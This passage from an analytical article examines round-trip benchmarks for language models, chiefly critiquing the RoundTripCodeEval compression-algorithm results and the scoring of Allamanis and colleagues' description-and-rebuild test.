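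The edit must also be transformative, meaning that it can't just add material and leave the original intact. Adding a French translation under each step of a recipe breaks this condition, because the inverse step only has to delete the French, even if the translation is terrible.

The edits in a test should be order-independent, meaning that a perfect model can recover the document whichever edit comes first. Suppose one edit numbers the entries in a ledger, its inverse leaves the numbers in place, and the comparison rule ignores them. A second edit sorts the entries by amount, and its inverse uses those numbers to restore the old order. The second edit can then be undone only if the first came before it. Order independence is a concern only when the comparison rule ignores some differences, because the order of the edits could not matter if every round trip returned exactly the same document.

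Error faithfulness requires mistakes in the forward step to survive the inverse step. Suppose a ledger lists several amounts and their total, and the model gets one amount wrong while converting the currency. When converting back, it could work out the correct amount from the total, and the error would disappear. The paper therefore requires the inverse step to be approximately injective. A left inverse doesn't have to be injective. For example, the run-length decoder is a valid left inverse, but it maps all 32 codes for "aaabbbcc" to the same string.

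The instructions also have to be precise. Nobody can reliably undo an edit that was meant to "make a recipe more appealing", because that instruction doesn't specify what changed. To find faulty edits, the designers ran each of the 2,125 edit pairs five times with each of two models. If both models scored below 80% on an edit, a language model classified the cause as a fault in the scoring, a fault in the instructions or a failure of the models. The designers then repaired the scoring, or rewrote or deleted instructions that even a perfect model couldn't have reversed. This procedure is sensible, but it can't catch edits that lose information the models happen to guess correctly, because those edits score well.

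### How comparison rules go wrong

The comparison rule determines how much information a forward step may lose. Alphabetising a recipe's ingredients destroys their original order, but the test is still valid if the rule ignores order. In general, the forward step may send two inputs to the same output only if the rule treats those inputs as the same.

Every rule makes mistakes in both directions, by accepting results it should reject and rejecting results it should accept.

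| Comparison rule | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Differences that the test has chosen to ignore, such as capital letters | Another valid answer, such as a run-length code that isn't in standard form |
| Numeric tolerance | A small error that matters, such as 50 missing from a balance of 50,000 | A harmless rounding difference just outside the limit |
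| Behavioural equivalence | A faulty program whose fault the tests miss | A sound program that differs in an unimportant way, such as the order of a list |
| Domain parser | Damage to a part of the document that the parser doesn't read | A sound document in a layout that the parser can't handle |
| A model as judge | A document that looks similar but has a serious error in one detail | A sound document that looks unfamiliar |

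Exact-match tests often accept reconstructions that differ from the original. Maveli and colleagues ignore capitalization and any spaces at the ends of a string, so "AAA" would pass as a reconstruction of "aAa", even though it has one run instead of three. They also let decimals differ by up to 0.001, which matters for arithmetic coding, where a single decimal can encode a whole string.

A check for behavioural equivalence is only as reliable as the tests it uses. Allamanis and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of Python problems, for their round trips. According to Gu and colleagues, another team found that many solutions that passed HumanEval's original tests were wrong, so it produced an extended version with better tests.

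Comparing structured files line by line has the opposite weakness, because it can count equivalent files as different. For example, a schema can restrict a column to a fixed set of values with either a separate table or a rule on the column. Dao and colleagues put lines in a stable order before comparing them, but this doesn't make those two designs match. They acknowledge that line counts can give too much weight to harmless differences and too little to small but critical ones.

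DELEGATE-52 uses a separate parser for each of its 52 fields of work to avoid both kinds of mistake. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which contribute 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but it lowers the score if 200 g becomes 800 g. The designers also checked that removing a given share of a document's blocks lowered the score by at least that share. This check covers missing content, but altered content needs its own, especially since it accounted for most of the damage that the strongest models did.

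The designers compared their parsers with simpler methods on 9,851 results. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, agreed most closely with the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean both ranked the results in the same order). The correlation fell to 0.47 on the harder cases, where the two documents had similar lengths. Judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained errors that mattered, while measures of textual overlap tended to give lower scores for harmless rewording.

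The paper concludes that general-purpose methods can't replace the parsers. But the comparison treats the parsers' scores as correct, so a low correlation shows only that the two methods disagree. Finding out which one is wrong would take an independent check, such as having people mark a sample of the documents.

### Requirements for any round-trip test

- Make sure that no two inputs in the test have the same correct forward output, unless the comparison rule treats them as the same.
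- If several answers are valid, either state the standard form in the prompt or accept all of them.
- If the forward step discards something, give the inverse step a record of what is missing. If that record is the original itself, edit the forward output before asking for the inverse.
- Choose forward steps that change the material. Adding to it isn't enough.
- Give the inverse step a few forward outputs with deliberate errors. If the original still comes back, the test will miss errors of that kind.
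- Try the comparison rule on harmless variants of the original, and on copies with details deleted or altered. It should pass the variants and fail the damaged copies.

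## How well do models run compression algorithms forwards and backwards?

Maveli and colleagues built their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, on four compression algorithms and published results for 15 open models, which anyone can download. The models have 1 to 33 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of them failed almost every test. Given five attempts at each string, the best model, QwQ-32B, correctly encoded 57.6% of strings with the simplest algorithm and none with the hardest.

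Maveli and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in January 2026. The Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July with the same conclusions in the abstract.

The benchmark has 250 synthetic inputs, from a few characters to several hundred. Some are patterned strings, such as repeated letters, palindromes and rows of keyboard letters. The rest imitate server logs, configuration files and small tables. Maveli and colleagues argue that invented data is good enough because a compression algorithm ignores what the characters mean. But meaning may still affect a model running the algorithm. GPT-4 decoded likely sentences much better than unlikely ones in shift ciphers, even though those ciphers ignore meaning too.

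### The four algorithms

The benchmark's version of run-length encoding turns "aaabbbcc" into the list (a,3), (b,3), (c,2).

LZW, named after Lempel, Ziv and Welch, replaces repeated stretches of text with numbers. It starts with a dictionary that assigns a number to each individual character. Each time it writes a number, it adds an entry for the stretch it just matched plus the next character. "aaabbbcc" becomes 97, 256, 98, 258, 99, 99, where 256 stands for "aa" and 258 for "bb". The decoder gets only the numbers and has to rebuild the dictionary as it goes.

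Arithmetic coding turns a whole string into one number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval among the characters in proportion to how often each occurs, keeps the part belonging to the first character, divides that part in the same way for the second, and so on. For "aaabbbcc", the first "a" narrows the interval to between 0.111 and 0.444, and the final number is about 0.18558. The decoder also needs the character counts, which include one for an end-of-string marker.

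Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes. It joins the two rarest characters into a group, then keeps joining the two rarest items until they form a single tree. A character's code records the left and right turns that lead to it. In "aaabbbcc", a can get the code 0, c the code 10 and b the code 11, so the string becomes 0001111111010. The encoder adds three zeros to fill the last byte and writes the two bytes as 31 and 208, together with the table of codes and the number of zeros it added. (The letters a and b are equally common, so which of them gets the shorter code depends on how the program breaks ties.)

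### The four tasks

For each string and each algorithm, the model faces four separate questions:

- Encode the string, given the encoder's program.
- Encode the string, given only the decoder's program.
- Decode the correct code, given the decoder's program.
- Decode the correct code, given only the encoder's program.

In the inversion tasks, the model receives only the program for the opposite direction. Each prompt specifies which way the program runs and instructs the model to use the inverse logic.

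Every prompt contains one worked example unrelated to compression. It traces a function that doubles the string "hi" and adds a letter at each end to make "bhihia". The example runs forwards even in the inversion tasks, so the model never sees an inversion carried out. The prompts ask for the answer without code or explanation, but each reply could run to 16,384 tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words), which left models trained to reason at length some room to do so.

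The main score is Pass@5, the share of inputs on which at least one of five sampled answers is correct. It is much more lenient than scoring a single answer. When QwQ-32B was given the run-length encoder and asked to encode strings, 32.0% of its individual answers were correct, but its Pass@5 was 57.6%.

### Results on run-length encoding

The table gives Pass@5, in percent, for run-length encoding, on which the models generally did best.

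| Model | Encode, given encoder | Encode, given decoder | Decode, given decoder | Decode, given encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
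| CodeGemma-7B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.0 | 28.0 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| Codestral-22B | 13.6 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.4 | 28.4 | 41.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.1 | 44.1 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Maveli and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to size. They say that models of up to 3.8 billion parameters lack the capacity for the task, and that models above 14 billion succeed through greater capacity and richer training. Size does help within a family. The three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from a larger reasoning model, score 7.2%, 26.0% and 39.1% on encoding, in order of size. But training seems to matter at least as much. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, did about twice as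 well at encoding as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same number of parameters. The largest model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, did worse than one with 9 billion parameters.

### Results on the other algorithms

QwQ-32B's Pass@5 scores across the four algorithms vary enormously. (Some of the reasoning models' scores appear to cover fewer than 250 inputs.)

| Algorithm | Encode, given encoder | Encode, given decoder | Decode, given decoder | Decode, given encoder |
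|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Models without reasoning training scored very low on the three harder algorithms, with none exceeding 7.6% on any LZW task, 1.2% on arithmetic coding or 3.9% on Huffman coding. When given the Huffman encoder, none of the 15 models encoded any string correctly.

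Whether encoding or decoding is harder depends on the algorithm and sometimes on the model. Maveli and colleagues say that encoding is easier for most models, which is true of arithmetic coding but not of Huffman coding. On arithmetic coding, QwQ-32B scored 27.6% on encoding and 2.3% on decoding, although an encoded number only has to be right to within 0.001, while a decoded string has to be right in every character. On run-length encoding, QwQ-32B was slightly better at encoding, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Codestral-22B were clearly better at decoding.

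Maveli and colleagues describe the two inversion tasks as the most challenging, but their best model, QwQ-32B, did better on them than when it could follow the program it was given. It encoded 66.8% of strings with run-length encoding when it saw only the decoder, nine points more than when it saw the encoder. With arithmetic coding the gain was 14 points. QwQ-32B scored higher at inversion in every comparison except Huffman encoding, where both scores were zero, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did so in all but one of the same comparisons. Some weaker models did worse at inversion, as expected. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's run-length encoding score fell from 9.6% to 0.8% when it had to invert the decoder.

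The stronger models may recognise a famous algorithm and use what they already know about it, so it hardly matters which program they see. If so, the inversion tasks don't reliably test whether a model can invert a program it has just read. The inversion prompts may also help, because only they state outright whether the program encodes or decodes. Either explanation would explain why inversion is no harder, but neither fully explains a gain of 14 points.

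### Longer and more repetitive inputs

Scores fell as inputs got longer. On arithmetic coding, nearly all models failed on strings of more than 100 characters. LZW scores dropped even more steeply, and run-length scores held up best. Huffman scores were close to zero at every length, which Maveli and colleagues think suggests that the algorithm itself is difficult for models. Still, the Huffman inputs solved by the most models were all short. For example, seven of 16 models solved "UUUUUUUU" and six solved "ABABABAB".

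An input's difficulty depends on more than its length. For LZW, 16 of 20 models solved "QWERTYUIOP", 14 solved the same letters in reverse, and ten solved each of "FOX BROWN LAZY QUICK JUMPS", "ITBVUUVBTI" and "MHYRFFRYHM". No pair of neighbouring characters occurs twice in any of these five strings, so the encoder never uses an entry it has added to the dictionary, and the correct code is the standard number of each character. A model could therefore solve all five without doing the part of LZW that compresses the input.

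By contrast, "PESSEPPESSEPPESSEPPES" does require the new entries, and none of the 20 models solved it. It has 21 characters, five fewer than the string about the fox. (Models also failed on a string of about 40 random symbols that doesn't need the new entries, so length or unfamiliarity must matter too.)

For run-length encoding, the hardest inputs included long DNA sequences, which none of 19 models solved. Most runs in these sequences are only one or two letters long, so the correct answer is a long list of pairs. Each run is easy to count, but a model has to count dozens of them without a mistake.

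### Two attempted remedies

Maveli and colleagues first tried self-critique, in which QwQ-32B reviewed its draft answer and either kept or revised it, for up to two rounds. On arithmetic coding, for which they report results on part of the dataset, the first round brought small gains and the second brought less. The inversion tasks started with lower scores than the other tasks and gained more, although on the full dataset QwQ-32B had done better on inversion even before self-critique. They conclude that the model soon reached the limit of what it could fix without outside help.

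Two rounds are too few to establish such a limit, and the procedure made it hard for the model to repair its answers. The model was told to leave analysis out of its rewrites, and its replies were capped at 1,024 tokens, a sixteenth of the maximum for the original answers. The procedure also stopped as soon as a draft matched the known answer, so a correct draft could never get worse. On a real problem, with no known answer to check against, self-critique could make a correct draft worse.

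The second remedy was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. Maveli and colleagues ran the reference programs, recorded a trace of every step, and discarded traces that contained errors or exceeded 3,000 lines. A language model rewrote the remaining traces as step-by-step reasoning in English, and they then trained QwQ-32B on these. The table gives its Pass@5 scores after this training, at the lower of two settings for how much its answers vary.

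| Algorithm | Encode, given encoder | Encode, given decoder | Decode, given decoder | Decode, given encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 80.0 | 86.0 | 76.5 | 86.0 |
| LZW | 87.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Arithmetic | 78.6 | 84.6 | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |

The score on LZW encoding rose from 18.0% to 87.5% after fine-tuning, a larger gain than the "modest" improvements the abstract attributes to these remedies. Scores before and after fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, though, because the later ones appear to come from much smaller samples. At the higher setting, LZW decoding reached 77.4%, while arithmetic decoding fell to 15.0%.

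Fine-tuning left large gaps between the tasks. The model still couldn't encode anything with Huffman coding, and with arithmetic coding it encoded far better than it decoded. Maveli and colleagues conclude that it had seen the correct steps and failed because it could not learn the rules linking the two directions. But the training cut off each example at 2,048 tokens, so longer traces presumably lost their endings and the model may not have seen all the correct steps. The run-length and LZW results also count against this conclusion, because with these two algorithms the model did at least as well on the inversion tasks as on the others, even though they say it had no explicit training on inversion.

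### The authors' explanation

Maveli and colleagues think the underlying problem is that models can't reliably maintain and invert an evolving state, meaning the counts, dictionary entries and intervals that change as an algorithm works through a string. A small error in any of these can make the final answer wrong. In their view, decoding partly hides this weakness because a model can use patterns in the code to get much of the string right. Inversion shows how little the model understands how the two programs are related.

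The near misses support the idea that some failures are slips. On run-length encoding, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were on average 84% similar to the correct ones, measured by the number of single-character changes separating them, but only 20% were exactly right. The lower scores on longer strings also fit this explanation, since each extra step is another chance for an error.

But a changing state can't by itself explain the differences between directions. The LZW decoder builds the same dictionary as the encoder, and the arithmetic decoder narrows the same interval. And if having to invert a program made a task much harder, the best model should have done worse on the inversion tasks. Huffman encoding doesn't fit the pattern of small slips either, because the models' answers were barely 1% similar to the correct ones. Maveli and colleagues attribute this to the tree the algorithm has to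 build. Such low similarity is surprising even for wrong answers, so the marking may be partly responsible.

Maveli and colleagues don't blame tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Run-length encoding consists of counting identical letters, which a model can easily miscount when it reads several as one token. If tokenization were the main obstacle, run-length encoding should have suffered badly, but it was the easiest of the four algorithms. Tokenization could still add some errors.

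The paper also lists several limitations. Most of the models tested were open, all the programs were in Python, and compression is only one kind of invertible task. Others include decompiling software (recovering source code from a finished program) and rearranging algebraic expressions. The benchmark also doesn't measure how models handle programs that interact with other software or run several processes at once.

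The choice of models matters most to readers now, because none of the 15 is newer than early 2025. More recent models still lose track of changing values in some tests. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each step set a variable to a fixed value. They did much worse on long sequences in which a variable's new value depended on its previous one, as a run-length count does, or was copied from another variable. On the hardest problems their scores fell almost to zero.

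Chen and colleagues asked models for the values of variables partway through a program's run. GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.5% right with its reasoning turned up and 7.8% with its reasoning at the minimum. This gain is in line with QwQ-32B's advantage over other models of its size. But after adjusting for the task, the model and other factors, they found no evidence that errors were more common for programs that had more data to keep track of over their whole run.

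## Do the compression results show faulty reasoning or faults in the test?

The compression results show both faulty reasoning and faults in the test. The failures on run-length encoding and LZW are real reasoning failures, because those two tests are sound apart from some confusing prompts. The arithmetic-coding results compare a leniently marked task with one that is often impossible, and the zero scores on Huffman encoding may come from the marking. The paper also has no score for a complete round trip, so it can't show that a model's encoding and decoding conflict.

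The calculations below rely on the programs, prompts and scores in the paper by Maveli and colleagues, but the team did not do these calculations. The code the team ran may differ in places from the programs in the paper.

### No score for a complete round trip

Maveli and colleagues conclude that models "struggle with true round-trip consistency", and they list their benchmark as a strict round-trip test. But they report results for the four tasks separately, and don't give the share of strings that a model got right in both directions or the share that came back unchanged when a model decoded its own code.

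The separate encoding and decoding scores give only a wide range for the share of strings a model got right in both directions. QwQ-32B, the best model, encoded 57.6% of strings with run-length encoding and decoded 53.2%, so it could have got anywhere from 10.8% to 53.2% right in both directions. At 53.2%, it would have correctly encoded every string it decoded correctly, and there would be no sign of a conflict. For all four tasks together, the range is 0% to 53.2%.

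These scores also allow five attempts in each direction. On single attempts, QwQ-32B got 32.0% of encodings and 26.1% of decodings right. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, both steps would be right in only about 8% of round trips, even without any inconsistency in the model.

Researchers may be able to find the real figure without running any model again. Each model gave five answers per string for each task, and Maveli and colleagues say they are releasing the outputs, so anyone who has them can match the answers string by string.

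The paper also makes contradictory claims about which direction is harder. Encoding is easier for most models according to one caption, but decoding scores are higher for most pairs of model and algorithm according to the main text. Of the 60 pairs, encoding scores higher in 22, decoding scores higher in 18, and 20 are tied, nearly all at zero.

### Arithmetic coding puts too much text into one number

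The widest gap between directions is on arithmetic coding, where QwQ-32B encoded 27.6% of inputs and decoded 2.3%. Maveli and colleagues say this is because the arithmetic in decoding is more fragile. But many of the inputs can't be decoded at all, which is a more basic problem.

The encoder returns one ordinary Python decimal, which holds 53 significant binary digits, or bits. A text needs more bits the longer and less predictable it is. If character i occurs fᵢ times among N characters, counting the end marker as one of them, arithmetic coding needs about

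Σ fᵢ log₂(N/fᵢ) bits.

One of the benchmark's inputs is a configuration file that begins "# Default values for mychart". It has 83 characters as printed, and the formula gives about 380 bits, roughly seven times what the number can hold. Each character the encoder reads narrows the interval. Around the twelfth, the interval becomes narrower than the gap between neighbouring decimals that Python can represent, so its two ends become the same number and the rest of the file has no effect on the result.

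The decoder also receives the count of each character, but about 2³²⁵ different strings have exactly the same counts as this file, and Python has fewer than 2⁶² floating-point numbers between 0 and 1. Huge numbers of these strings must therefore share a code, so no decoder can reliably recover inputs like this one.

The paper doesn't give the length of every input, so how many are impossible is uncertain. If the 250 inputs are spread evenly over the benchmark's 45 or so categories, about two-thirds of them are log lines, configuration files or tables, and nearly all of those would be too long. Many of the DNA sequences and random strings would also be too long. A perfect model might then score no more than a third on decoding.

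Maveli and colleagues don't seem to have removed these inputs. Most models' arithmetic-coding scores are multiples of 0.4%, which is one input in 250. (If the expected answer was whatever the reference decoder printed, the task would be possible, but the expected answer often wouldn't be the original text.)

Still, 2.3% is far below a third. The string "QWERTYUIOP" needs only 38 bits, so its code contains enough information to recover it. QwQ-32B must have failed on many short strings like this one, and those failures are due to the model rather than the test.

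Encoding, by contrast, is marked too generously. The scoring rule accepts any number within 0.001 of the right one. This rule appears among the settings for self-critique, but presumably applied to the main results too. "QWERTYUIOP" has ten different letters, so with the end marker there are eleven symbols, each taking up one eleventh of the interval. After three letters, the interval is 11⁻³ wide, or about 0.00075, so a model that gets those three right and then picks any number in the interval will pass.

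The correct code for this string is about 0.529385, so an answer of 0.529 would earn full marks. To decode 0.529, the benchmark's program in effect multiplies it by 11, uses the whole-number part to choose a symbol, and repeats with the fractional part. The results are 5.819, 9.009, 0.099 and 1.089. With the symbols in alphabetical order and numbered from zero, 5 is Q, 9 is W, 0 is E and 1 is the end marker, so the program decodes 0.529 as "QWE". An encoding that the benchmark marks as correct can therefore fail a round trip through the benchmark's own decoder.

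The tolerance also lets some random guesses pass. A model that wrote five random numbers between 0 and 1 would pass on about 1% of the inputs. Seven of the 15 models scored between 0.4% and 1.2% on this task, which is no better than guessing.

The drop from 27.6% to 2.3% is therefore weak evidence that decoding is harder for the model. A fairer test would have the encoder return a string of bits, of any length needed, and would accept any answer that decodes to the original.

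### Equally good Huffman codes

Most strings have several equally good Huffman codes. In "aaabbbcc", a and b are equally common, so swapping their codes still produces 13 bits, but only the program's choice counts as correct.

That choice depends on how heapq, a standard Python module, orders equal items. The program imports the module, so the prompt doesn't include the code that breaks the tie. In "QWERTYUIOP" every letter occurs once. Even if a model follows the program's rule for which branch gets a 0, ties allow 10! = 3,628,800 different codebooks, all of which encode the string in 34 bits.

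Accepting only one code is reasonable if the task is to predict exactly what a program returns. It makes less sense in a test of whether a model can compress text recoverably, since the text can be recovered from all the other codes too.

The usual remedy of running the decoder on the model's answer wouldn't work here unless the decoder were changed. It doesn't use the codebook it receives and rebuilds its own tree from the character counts. If a model encoded "aaabbbcc" with the codes for a and b swapped and supplied the matching codebook, the decoder would return "bbbaaacc".

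However, ties can't explain all the zeros. None of the 15 models encoded any input correctly, even though two of the inputs are as simple as "UUUUUUUU" and "ABABABAB". If the frequency table lists only the characters in the string, U gets the code 0 and the first string becomes a single byte, 0. For the second, the program assigns 0 to A and 1 to B, which is also the obvious choice, and the string becomes the byte 85. It is hard to believe that every model got both strings wrong on every attempt.

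The similarity scores are also suspicious. QwQ-32B's Huffman encodings were on average 0.00% similar to the expected answers, and the score was still zero after fine-tuning. Even a wrong answer should share a few brackets and digits with the right one if it is in the right format. Most likely, the models' answers and the expected answers were in different formats, or the scoring program failed to read them. Until someone reads the raw answers, we can infer little about the models' reasoning from these zeros.

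In Huffman decoding, the input that the most models solved was "UUUUUUUU", which seven of 16 got right. The decoder as printed crashes on this input. When U is the only character in the table, the tree is a single point with no branches, but the decoder tries to follow a branch anyway. A model that traced the program faithfully would report an error and be marked wrong, while one that ignored the program and saw from the table that U occurs eight times would be marked right.

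### Missing inputs and small samples

QwQ-32B's run-length scores are consistent with a total of 250 inputs, but its other scores aren't. The table gives the input counts that match both its Pass@5 and single-answer scores. The last column shows what Pass@5 would be if the missing inputs counted as failures.

| Task | Reported Pass@5 | Matching count | With missing inputs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
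| Arithmetic, encode | 27.6 | 48 of 174 | 19.2 |
| Arithmetic, decode | 2.3 | 4 of 173 | 1.6 |
| LZW, encode | 18.0 | 33 of 183 | 13.2 |
| LZW, decode | 12.6 | 23 of 183 | 9.2 |
| Huffman, decode | 7.9 | 12 of 152 | 4.8 |

It is unclear why the inputs are missing. The model may have run out of space before it reached an answer, which would happen most often on long inputs. If so, the reported scores are too high, and comparisons between algorithms are unreliable because each algorithm's score covers a different set of strings.

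The samples after fine-tuning are much smaller. The arithmetic decoding score of 30.77% is 4 out of 13, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 58%. When the setting that controls how much answers vary is higher, the score is 15.00%, which fits 3 out of 20. That score is about half the first, but the two results differ by only one correct answer and come from different numbers of strings.

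The training was also very brief. After filtering, Maveli and colleagues had 87 to 98 usable examples per algorithm. They trained the model on these three times in batches of 32, so each version of the model had only about 9 to 12 updates. That is too few to show that the model can't learn the rules linking the two directions.

The filter may also have made the results look better, because discarding long traces would have left mostly short strings. If the test strings went through the same filter, part of the rise in LZW encoding from 18.0% to 87.5% came from easier inputs.

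Self-critique has a related flaw. It stopped as soon as a draft was correct, so each revision gave the model another chance to be right. A model that changed its wrong answers at random would have improved a little, so the small gains on arithmetic coding may partly be luck.

### Contradictory prompts

The printed prompt for run-length decoding describes the required output as a list of pairs, but the correct answer is a string. A model that followed this description would write a list and fail. The inversion prompt has the same mistake, but it also explicitly instructs the model to work out the decoding function, which may be why QwQ-32B did better on that version.

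Every prompt also gives conflicting instructions about reasoning. The opening message tells the model to check its answer with a round trip and correct it. The question then forbids explanations and reasoning, but the worked example includes five lines of reasoning. Models such as QwQ-32B, which reason before they answer, could still carry out the check, but the others could not do so without breaking the ban on reasoning.

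When Chen and colleagues had models predict what programs would do, turning reasoning off lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score from 63.8% to 8.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 39.4% to 6.3%. Some of the very low scores in the compression benchmark may therefore show only what models can do without written working, not whether they know the algorithm.

### The failures that remain

The problems with precision and ties don't affect run-length encoding or LZW. Both produce whole numbers and give each string exactly one correct code, and their decoders recover every string in the benchmark from that code. Wrong answers on these tasks are usually genuine errors, except for some that the prompts may have caused.

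The string "PESSEPPESSEPPESSEPPES", which none of 20 models solved with LZW, is a good example. Its correct code is

80, 69, 83, 83, 69, 80, 256, 258, 260, 262, 259, 261, 257.

The first six numbers stand for the letters P, E, S, S, E and P. The other seven refer to dictionary entries built during compression, such as 256 for "PE" and 262 for "PES". To write this code, a model has to add twelve entries and look up seven of them. A person could do it with pencil and paper in a few minutes.

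The easiest inputs, by contrast, hardly test the algorithms, in run-length encoding as well as LZW. Three of the five easiest run-length strings have no run longer than one letter, so the correct answer just pairs each character with a 1. Mistral-7B's run-length encoding score of 2.0% amounts to five strings, probably of this kind. Even the low scores of small models may overstate how much of the algorithm they could carry out.

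Scores on long inputs are harder to interpret. A model that gets each run right 99% of the time would write a list of 100 runs without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 97% per run, it would succeed 5% of the time. Under exact-match scoring, a model could therefore have learned the procedure well and still fail nearly every long string. This is a real weakness in reliability, since an ordinary program would make no such mistakes, but it would also appear in a test of either direction alone.

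The valid results also don't show that one direction is consistently harder. Across run-length encoding and LZW, models score higher on encoding in 14 of the 30 pairs of model and algorithm, higher on decoding in ten, and the same on both in six. The evidence is consistent with models making frequent mistakes in long calculations in either direction. It doesn't show that they use contradictory rules for encoding and decoding.

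### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the frontier models of late 2026 on RoundTripCodeEval or a similar test of exact inversion. Scores for models from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to how current models would do. Newer evidence comes from forward tests, in which a model predicts what a program will return.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on 684 of the short Python functions in CRUXEval, using each function's original input and ten altered versions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predicted about 99% of outputs on the original inputs, compared with GPT-4's 81% in 2024. On the altered inputs, Gemini 3 Pro still got 99.4% right, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%. GPT-5.2 got every version right for only 56% of the functions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97%.

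GPT-5.2's drop might be explained by familiarity with the published benchmark, but the smaller GPT-5 Nano barely dropped, from 96.8% to 96.6%. Spiess and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model may make it less prone to overfitting. They also ran the models on their default settings, so these two may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

The models did worse when the altered input made the function fail with an error. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. The models were asked for a value, which may have encouraged them to invent one.

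Models also still make more mistakes on longer calculations. Chen and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of predictions. In each pair, the same model made predictions about the same Python program on two inputs, one giving a short run and the other a longer one. The model was right only on the short run in 528 pairs and only on the long run in 147. With its reasoning turned up, Qwen3.8-27B, the closest of their models in size to QwQ-32B, scored 82.0% on short runs and 44.2% on long ones.

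## What changes when the middle step is a description in ordinary language?

An English description of a program almost always leaves something out, whereas a run-length code contains everything needed to rebuild the string. The model has to fill the gap when it turns the description back into code, and it can often do so by guessing what such a program usually does. A round trip through English may therefore return correct code when the description was poor, or even when the original program was faulty.

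### Describing code and rebuilding it

Allamanis and colleagues call their score round-trip correctness. Each test starts with a stretch of code in a working file:

1. The model sees the code in its context and describes it in at most 128 characters.
2. The examiner deletes the code and puts a "TODO" comment containing the description in its place.
3. The model, which can no longer see the deleted code, writes new code to carry out the comment.
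4. The examiner runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the software still gives the right results.

Let x be the original code, y a description of it, and x̂ the code rebuilt from that description. The comparison rule, sim(x̂, x), gives 1 if the rebuilt code passes every unit test and 0 if it doesn't. With N_f descriptions and N_b rebuilt versions of each, the score is the average

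RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f × N_b)) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x).

The team used three descriptions and one rebuilt version of each, so every item scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

One test item came from a Python library. The original code kept a window of recent elements and, whenever the window was full, lowered the count for the oldest one. Gemini Pro described this code three times. One description left out the condition that the window had to be full, one was right, and one was wrong. Only the right description led to code that passed, so the item scored 1/3. The passing code removed the oldest element from the window, whereas the original only read it, but this made no difference because the window drops its oldest element anyway when a new one arrives.

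The example also shows that a middle step in English is useful because a person can read it. All three rebuilt versions were reasonable attempts to follow their descriptions, so the errors came from the forward step.

### How much the description contributes

The lift, as explained earlier, is the round-trip score minus the score with an uninformative comment, ε, in place of the description:

lift(x) = RTC(x) − average of sim(x̂, x) when the model sees only ε.

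The table gives their results on HumanEval, in percent. The first column of scores shows how often the model solved the problems when given the benchmark's own descriptions. The "no description" column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

| Model | Benchmark's description | Round trip | No description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
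| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 have almost the same round-trip score, but Gemini Nano 2's score depends less on the descriptions. It could solve most of the tasks it got right without any description, probably because the inverse step still includes the function's inputs and its name, which can reveal most of the task, as is_palindrome does.

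Every model did worse on the round trip than with the benchmark's own descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues say this is because the benchmark's descriptions include examples of inputs and outputs, which the models weren't asked to write, and because the models' descriptions add errors. The limit of 128 characters presumably hurt too.

The round-trip scores nevertheless put the models in nearly the same order as the ordinary scores. The correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science problems, with seven models in each comparison.

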